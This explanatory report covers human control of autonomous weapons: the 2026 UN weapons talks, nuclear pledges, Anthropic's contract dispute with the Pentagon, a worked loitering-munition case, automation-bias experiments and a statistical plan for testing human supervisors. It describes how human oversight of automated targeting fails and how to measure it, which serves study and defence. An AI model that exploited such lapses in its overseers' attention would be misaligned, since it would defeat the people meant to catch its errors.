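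Governments disagreed about when people must exercise control. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will, reports that the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked them whether the law always requires direct oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether a person may act earlier. Governments also disagreed about whether the requirement for human control was new. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair moved the requirement from the section on existing law to the one on duties specific to autonomous weapons.

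Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported on 4 September 2026 that US and Russian opposition still put an agreement in doubt. The group adopted its report by consensus that evening. The final phrase seems to be "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate", based on how the chair and the Turkish delegate referred to it. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed.

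The adopted text defines a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the definition covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair put on record that a weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision. Under this definition, the drone would probably count as autonomous even when its operator approves every attack. The rules would then apply to it, but this classification wouldn't show whether people actually control it.

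EJIL:Talk! raises a further problem with the word "combination", which might require states to review equipment that is not a weapon. For example, a radar on one hill, software in a distant headquarters and a missile on a truck might together be able to find and attack a target, and a different radar could replace the first an hour later. Such a broad review could be useful for assigning roles, since the person best placed to notice a mistake may be looking at the radar rather than the missile.

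The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, thinks the text omits two essential limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. An ordinary truck can also be a lawful target while it carries ammunition, but it may be carrying civilian goods by the time a weapon arrives. A tank's status rarely changes in this way, so the proposal would leave fewer judgements for the last moment, though a tank's crew can still surrender.

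The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed the decision on whether the instrument will be legally binding until the end of that period. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that an October proposal had called for a "draft protocol", meaning a treaty text, by 2028.

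The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", and the ICRC regretted it. The elements remain guidance until at least 2028, but a force that is buying weapons now can still write them into its own specifications.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain promised the same year to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons, however it uses AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

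The agreement with China was a statement by two leaders, with no inspections, and did not include Russia. A later US president can drop an earlier president's policy review. The Senate bill's ban on letting AI decide would be harder to undo, because that would take another law.

These promises are also easy to make, because hardly anyone wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The harder cases involve the warnings that reach a leader before the decision. Suppose software reports 200 incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. The president makes the final decision, so every promise is kept, but the report may be wrong and there is little time to check it. The American wording partly addresses this because it covers "informing" the president as well as executing the order. An assessor could also ask for a second-sensor check at the warning stage, as in the 1979 false alarm.

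### Anthropic's attempt to set the human role by contract

A supplier can also try to set the roles people must play. In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy products out of military systems.

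Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei wrote in February that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he thought such weapons might one day be important for defence. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose. Its officials argued that the law and the military chain of command should set the limits, and that a company should not have a veto over operations. In court, the government added that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A force could discover in the middle of a battle that a supplier had changed what its software does.

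The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November. The dispute is over how the government may treat a supplier, so a final judgment might not settle how much human control a weapon requires.

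The Pentagon has a good point about who should decide. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and if five suppliers each wrote their own clause, a commander might have to follow different rules for each program on the same screen. In Anthropic's favor, the maker often knows best where its product fails, and a government can rewrite its own directive in 90 days, while a contract would have kept the limit in place until both sides agreed to change it.

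The clause would have protected little even if it had been accepted. It concerned weapons that act alone, so Claude could still have helped propose targets for an officer to approve, and that approval can become a formality. The clause would also have been hard to enforce, because Amodei did not know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike and so could hardly have known whether the Pentagon was keeping to a clause about how Claude was used. A force that dislikes one supplier's terms can also buy from another. It would be more useful for a contract to state the conditions in which the supplier has tested the model and require the force to record who approved each use outside those conditions.

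### One loitering munition under all the rules

Suppose an army wants a munition that circles over a 10-by-10-kilometre area for up to an hour and dives on a mobile missile launcher when its camera recognises one. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence reports that Russia first used such a weapon, the V2U, in February 2025, and that it can find and attack targets without an operator.

The army can buy three versions. In the first, an officer picks four particular launchers from a reconnaissance picture, and the munition has no link after launch. In the second, it may attack any launcher in the area, but a supervisor watches its video and can abort. In the third, it may attack any launcher and has no link. The table assumes that the commander has checked the area for civilians, and uses the 2023 version of the US directive:

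| Rule | Four chosen launchers, no link | Any launcher, with a link | Any launcher, no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Can be lawful | Can be lawful; the supervisor must abort if the target proves wrong | Can be lawful if the commander can limit the effects beforehand |
| US directive | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Operator-supervised; senior review | Autonomous; senior review |
| UN text of September 2026 | Probably outside the definition | Autonomous | Autonomous |
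| ICRC's proposed limits | Probably not covered | Allowed | Allowed |
| British policy | Acceptable | Acceptable | Probably acceptable, since people set the limits |
| NATO's principles | Doubtful | Acceptable | Doubtful |
| China's 2022 paper | In neither class | Acceptable | In neither class |

The deciding factor in the US directive and the UN text is who chose the target. The chair of the UN group explained that a formation personnel have identified counts as a specific group, but a class of targets from which the weapon chooses does not. In NATO's principles and the Chinese paper, the deciding factor is whether someone can stop the weapon. The first version therefore does not need the American senior review, although nobody can call it off, while the second does need it, although it is the only one a human can stop after launch.

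How easily the first version passes also depends on whether the launchers have stayed where they were. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher in the middle of the area can leave it in seven and a half minutes. If the picture is 20 minutes old, the launcher could be more than 13 kilometres away, and the munition may find another unit's launcher that no officer has looked at. Just Security raises the same problem with a swarm sent after a tank formation that has since scattered. The sensible reading is that an officer who chose four vehicles chose only those four. Once the picture is too old to distinguish the chosen launchers from others, the army should treat the first version as the third and send it for senior review.

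Small changes to the target list also matter. If the army adds trucks that carry missiles, the ICRC's limits would rule out the second and third versions, because an ordinary truck is military only by its use. If the army adds the soldiers who guard the launchers, the ICRC would ban both versions. The American categories would stay the same in either case.

The second version satisfies the most rules, but only while its link works. If the enemy jams the link ten minutes into the flight, the munition becomes the third version for the remaining 50 minutes, although no one decided to use that version. The army can prevent this by making the munition stop looking for targets when it loses the link. If the army wants the munition to keep looking, it should seek approval for the third version from the start, and the commander should judge every mission as though no one will be able to stop the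 munition.

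## Testing whether people can do the roles they are given

A supervisor who can abort a munition's attack may still not notice a wrong target in time. A force can test for this before it accepts the weapon by planting known errors and counting how many the supervisor catches. It should expect some poor results, because in experiments since the 1990s, people helped by a computer have missed problems that people without one caught easily.

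### How a helpful machine makes people miss things

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite better evidence.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on both kinds that she and her colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. For half of the students, a computer announced the events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges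 and map were always right.

Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Because the computer was usually right, students who had it still got about 89 of the 100 events right, compared with 84 for those working alone. A force that tested only overall accuracy would approve this computer without noticing that it had made people much worse failsafes.

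The Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cites was smaller and simpler than its reputation suggests. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain report that 64 engineering students chose, on paper, which missile in flight to redirect to a new target. Each student solved one problem with the computer's ranking of the missiles and one without. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because they had received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

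Students decided faster with the ranking, but it made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. They gave more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that this does not prove that the ranking caused the mistakes, and the problem with extra intelligence may have been harder anyway. They still left the ranking out of their next prototype, in which the computer would list every missile that could reach the target and the person would choose.

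Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. They eliminated the most when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out, and fewer when the computer also helped to devise the strategy. They let the most boxes through when they worked entirely by hand, so the experiment supports automating the execution of a task.

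Endsley reported a likely reason in 1995, after an experiment with an expert system that helped people navigate. When the system failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide what to do. They had probably lost track because they had been reading the system's conclusions instead of working things out for themselves. People who kept more control lost less awareness of the situation.

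Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment using a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten partly or fully obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds they then received advice, which could be right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst. Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time.

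In one survey, people who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer on an AI's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent for people with some knowledge and experience of AI, and 16 per cent for those with the most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors. But the survey compared different people, so it cannot show what a course would do.

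Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. When practising with no time limit, people identified on average only 2.65 of five aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. Among those who did badly in practice, people with more knowledge of AI made better use of its advice, with the proportion of correct decisions rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

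### Warnings, explanations and confidence scores

Skitka's group tried several remedies on 144 more students, who did a similar task alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to the computer's instructions or adding a second crew member made no difference, and telling students that they must check every instruction did not significantly help. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. None of the remedies reduced omission errors. A force can therefore train people to question a machine's instructions, but training them to notice problems it fails to report is harder.

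Explanations can make things worse when a person is busy. For *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 qualified US Army pilots over four sessions in a simulator where they did several tasks at once. Software estimated each pilot's workload and could take over some of the tasks. In two of the four sessions, the display showed what the automation was doing and why. The researchers also varied whether the software took over by itself or only after the pilot agreed.

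Vogl and colleagues expected the explanations to reduce the pilots' workload, but they increased it. With the explanations, the pilots also understood the situation less well and were worse at predicting what would happen next. Having to agree to each handover, by contrast, helped pilots keep their understanding of the situation and rely on the automation more appropriately. The researchers recommend plain displays by default, with explanations on demand or only in certain phases of a flight.

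That advice suits a pilot handling several tasks at once better than an officer approving a strike on a building. The officer has minutes to decide and needs to know how old the evidence is, which is different from knowing what the software is doing. The experiment also did not test whether pilots could stop a wrong attack. Pilots watched an automated task less closely when they had chosen to hand it over. Vogl and colleagues count this as a benefit, but a person acting as a failsafe may need to watch closely.

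Explanations on demand add work, because someone has to ask for them. In a 1986 flight simulation by Aretz and colleagues, the effort of asking an expert system for advice was enough to lower performance. When the advice appeared automatically, performance was better than with no advice.

Confidence scores can help people decide faster, though not necessarily better. In *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, Endsley and Kiris (1993) showed a system's recommendations to 45 Air Force pilots and 45 students. The system's confidence appeared as a percentage, a bar, a rank, or a label of high, medium or low, or was not shown. Both groups decided fastest with the labels. Endsley and Kiris also cite an experiment by Selcon in which probabilities sped up decisions only when one option was clearly ahead. When the probabilities were close, people took longer than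 they did without them. A supervisor with eight seconds to decide may therefore be better off without a display that rates an object 52 per cent missile and 48 per cent aircraft.

Telling people how reliable a machine is overall has little influence on them. Horowitz and Kahn told some people that the AI had undergone "extensive testing and training" and others that it was still being tested and trained. The first description made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer. People who already distrusted AI took little notice of the description.

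A sense of responsibility may help more. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots in a simulated cockpit and tried to make some of them feel more accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Ordering people to be accountable may therefore not change how they work.

### What a laboratory can show about combat

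Most of these volunteers were students or members of the public. They were safe, worked for an hour or two, and had little reason to care about a missed gauge. Soldiers may do better because they have more training and far more at stake, or worse because they may be exhausted, frightened or under pressure from a superior. Expertise doesn't remove the problem, since radiologists at every level of experience have read mammograms less accurately after a computer gave them wrong advice.

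The machines in these experiments also failed unusually often. Skitka's machine was wrong or silent on 12 events in 100, and the students knew it might be. A crew whose machine has been right for a year has much less reason to look for errors. Such a crew's miss rate could therefore be higher than the students' 41 per cent, although practice and motivation might bring it below that.

Laboratory experiments are better at revealing which arrangements cause trouble than at predicting how often it will occur in war. They also become outdated, since the computer advice in the older ones was far simpler than a paragraph from a current language model. The newer experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected did not test whether a person could stop an attack. A force therefore has to test its own people on its own system.

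### A test plan

The assessor should settle the standard before the test, because it is tempting to find a reason why each miss did not count. The plan has seven steps:

1. State what the person must catch or decide in each role, how quickly, and how many misses the force will accept.
2. Build a set of errors from past accidents, trials and near misses, such as a false track, an unmarked helicopter or an old record of a building.
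3. Mix the errors with sound cases, and do not tell the people being tested how many there are or when they will appear.
4. Record what the person opens or asks, when they order a halt, and when the system actually stops.
5. Repeat the test with light and heavy workloads, with rested and tired people, and after the machine has been reliable or unreliable for some time.
6. Check what happens when someone refuses an attack.
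7. Repeat everything after several months of ordinary use, and after any major change to the software or the display.

The test needs sound targets as well as planted errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90 of 100 planted errors and 85 of 100 sound targets. The reviewer can hardly tell them apart, and commanders will soon start ignoring the rejections.

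Timing each stage separately shows what to fix. Suppose a false track appears, and the operator enlarges it after 6 seconds and presses the halt button after 11. The gun fires at 12 seconds and the halt takes effect at 13, so the operator fails the test despite having noticed the error. A halt circuit that worked two seconds faster would have prevented the shot, but more training might not have.

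It is harder to measure when a person notices something. An eye tracker can show that an operator looked at a warning, but people can look straight at contradictory information without taking it in. Interviews afterwards are also unreliable. The pilots Mosier and colleagues tested were likely to "remember" cues that had not been there. The operator's first recorded question, spoken warning or check is usually better evidence.

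People should be tested again when the display changes, because experience with the old one can mislead them. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that the interface contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends keeping designs consistent and telling existing users clearly about any changes in a new version.

A simulator is the safest place to plant errors, and nobody should plant them in a system that can fire. An assessor can also add false targets to a real list that officers are reviewing, but only if a separate barrier keeps any false target an officer approves from reaching an aircrew.

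### How many errors to plant

A few trials are enough to expose a bad arrangement. If people miss 41 per cent of errors, as Skitka's students did, there is a 93 per cent chance that they will miss at least one of five errors. It takes many more trials to show that people rarely miss errors.

Suppose the true miss rate is p. The chance of catching all n planted errors is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a miss rate of p or higher with 95 per cent confidence, the assessor needs this chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

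(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For small values of p, this gives n of about 3/p. If nobody misses an error in n trials, the miss rate is therefore below about 3/n. Showing that it is under 1 per cent takes about 300 trials. The test needs to be longer if it allows any misses:

| Miss rate to rule out | No misses allowed | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 trials | 22 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
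| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A longer test can be a better choice than the shortest one, which a good crew can fail through bad luck. A crew that misses 1 per cent of errors has a 55 per cent chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. If the assessor uses 124 trials and allows two misses, the same crew has an 87 per cent chance of passing. The assessor must choose the test beforehand, because adding trials after a miss until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the 95 per cent figure.

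The acceptable miss rate depends on the harm a miss would cause. If software is likely to propose 50 wrong targets a year and the force will accept at most one wrong attack, people can miss no more than 2 per cent of them. Showing that they meet this limit takes about 150 trials without a miss. If the force cannot accept even one wrong attack, a human check will not be enough by itself, and the force also needs to make the software propose fewer wrong targets.

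Three hundred trials with one excellent operator would show only how well that operator performs. Spreading them over 30 operators, with ten trials each, better represents the force, but one person's results tend to be similar, so ten trials with one person provide less information than ten with different people. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between one person's results. If r is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and the 300 trials provide only as much information as about 158 independent ones. If the operators missed no errors, the test would then show a miss rate below about 1.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

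Realistic tests are also slow. If one event in 1,000 is an error and an event occurs every 30 seconds, a test with 300 errors takes 2,500 hours. At Skitka's rate of 12 errors per 100 events, it takes about 21 hours. A force can use a short test with frequent errors to check whether people recognise them, and a longer test with rare errors to check whether they stay alert. The longer test could aim to rule out a 5 per cent miss rate. That requires 59 errors and takes about 490 hours, or eight hours each for about 60 operators.

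The calculation applies only to errors like the ones in the test. An operator who catches 300 false tracks may still miss an outdated database entry. An assessor in 2002 would probably not have planted the combination of faults that led a Patriot battery to shoot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

### Pass and fail signs for each role

Counting missed errors works best for testing people in the failsafe role. Testing an essential operator requires comparing accuracy with and without the person, and testing a moral agent requires cases that reveal whether the person is weighing moral considerations at all.

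| Role | What to test | Signs of a pass | Signs of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential operator | The same attacks with the person, and with the software alone | Accuracy drops clearly without the person under the expected conditions | The software does as well alone, or the person's corrections lower accuracy |
| Moral agent | Pairs of cases that differ in one morally important fact | Decisions and reasons change with the facts, and refusals stand | Nearly everything gets approved for the same reasons, or superiors reverse refusals without new evidence |
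| Failsafe | Planted faults among sound cases | The person halts the system before it does unacceptable harm, and seldom halts it needlessly | Too many misses, late halts, or a crew that stops everything |

Paired cases avoid the need to agree on one correct answer. In the case of the garage with six civilians living above it, the assessor can tell 20 officers that it holds the rocket launcher, which is about to fire, and another 20 that it holds the army truck, which can wait until morning. If 18 officers approve the first strike and four approve the second, the difference in military need is affecting their judgement. If 18 approve the first and 17 the second, they are probably approving whatever they receive. The officers should also write down their reasons before they learn what the others decided.

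A test of whether officers refuse bad targets has to include the people who can overrule them. Suppose the assessor plants 20 targets that nobody should attack. The officers refuse 18, but a superior who is behind schedule reinstates six of those, so eight attacks go ahead. A test of the officers alone would record a failure rate of 10 per cent, although the headquarters as a whole failed to stop 40 per cent of the attacks.

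The assessor can also have the commander in the exercise press for a quick answer or question a refusal, as a real commander might. The test should continue after the exercise, since a penalty for refusing may come months later as a bad report or a missed promotion. If officers who refuse more often than others keep leaving the post, those who remain will learn to refuse less often.

When a person fails in a role, the force can give them more time, better information or fewer cases, and then test again. It can also remove the role from the specification and limit the weapon accordingly. Reminding the person to check more carefully is unlikely to work, judging by the "Verify" prompt.

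### Keeping rarely used skills alive

Ordinary duty seldom requires supervisors to notice that the machine has left something out, decide with incomplete information, or stop the system, so they need to practise all three. Practice on the controls maintains manual skill, but it does not address the lapses of attention, excessive trust and lost awareness that Kaber and Endsley also list as problems caused by taking people out of direct control.

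Training should let people experience the machine failing. In experiments, an aid's failures have affected how people later behave towards it more than its good performance has. A trainee who has approved an attack on a simulated school because the target record was out of date will probably check the date next time. The failures should vary, or trainees will learn to spot one kind and relax once they have found it.

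Teaching people how the system reaches its conclusions also helps. Endsley and Kiris cite a 1985 study by Hall in which people who received a detailed description of an expert system's rules needed fewer questions to work out why it had made a diagnosis. Nobody can describe a modern neural network in the same way, but instructors can teach which data it uses, where it has failed before and what it cannot detect.

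Armies already hold exercises that would suit these tests. Madison and colleagues describe the US Army's Warfighter exercises, in which command posts in several places face a live opponent in a simulation. The opponent is free to try deceptions that the writers of a test would not have thought of. Smaller staff exercises let a commander train a headquarters without deploying the whole unit. An assessor could plant outdated records and false tracks in either kind of exercise.

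The tests can show how often people need refresher training. Suppose a crew catches 95 per cent of planted faults right after training, 90 per cent after one month and 80 per cent after three. If the force requires 85 per cent, it should repeat the training about every two months. Another crew, or another skill in the same crew, might need refreshing only every six months, so an annual course for everybody is hard to justify.

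### Whether good results last

The usual objection to such tests is that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. A crew on a test range is rested and expects trouble. After six quiet months, the same crew may approve targets while chatting about other things, because people learn to trust a machine that is always right. The objection is sound even when the first result is excellent, because a crew's catching all 300 errors in spring does not show that it would still catch them in autumn.

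Repeating the test without warning solves much of this problem. The assessor needs about 75 planted errors in each of the two tests to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 95 to 80 per cent. A force with 60 crews that plants one error a week for each crew would reach 75 in less than two weeks. It could then track the catch rate through the year instead of relying on a single certificate.

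However, planting errors every week changes the routine it is meant to measure. Crews who expect an error a week will probably pay more attention than crews who expect one every few years. The extra attention is welcome, but the measured catch rate holds only while the planting continues. If a commander cancels it, the force should stop relying on that rate when it decides which modes and targets to allow.

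Crews may also come to assume that anything strange is another test. This does little harm when someone is reviewing buildings as possible targets, because the right response to a suspicious target is the same whether it is real or planted. But a ship's crew that dismisses a real missile as an exercise could be killed. Unannounced tests for ships' crews should therefore take place only in a simulator or in port, and crews should know that no track on their screens at sea is a test.
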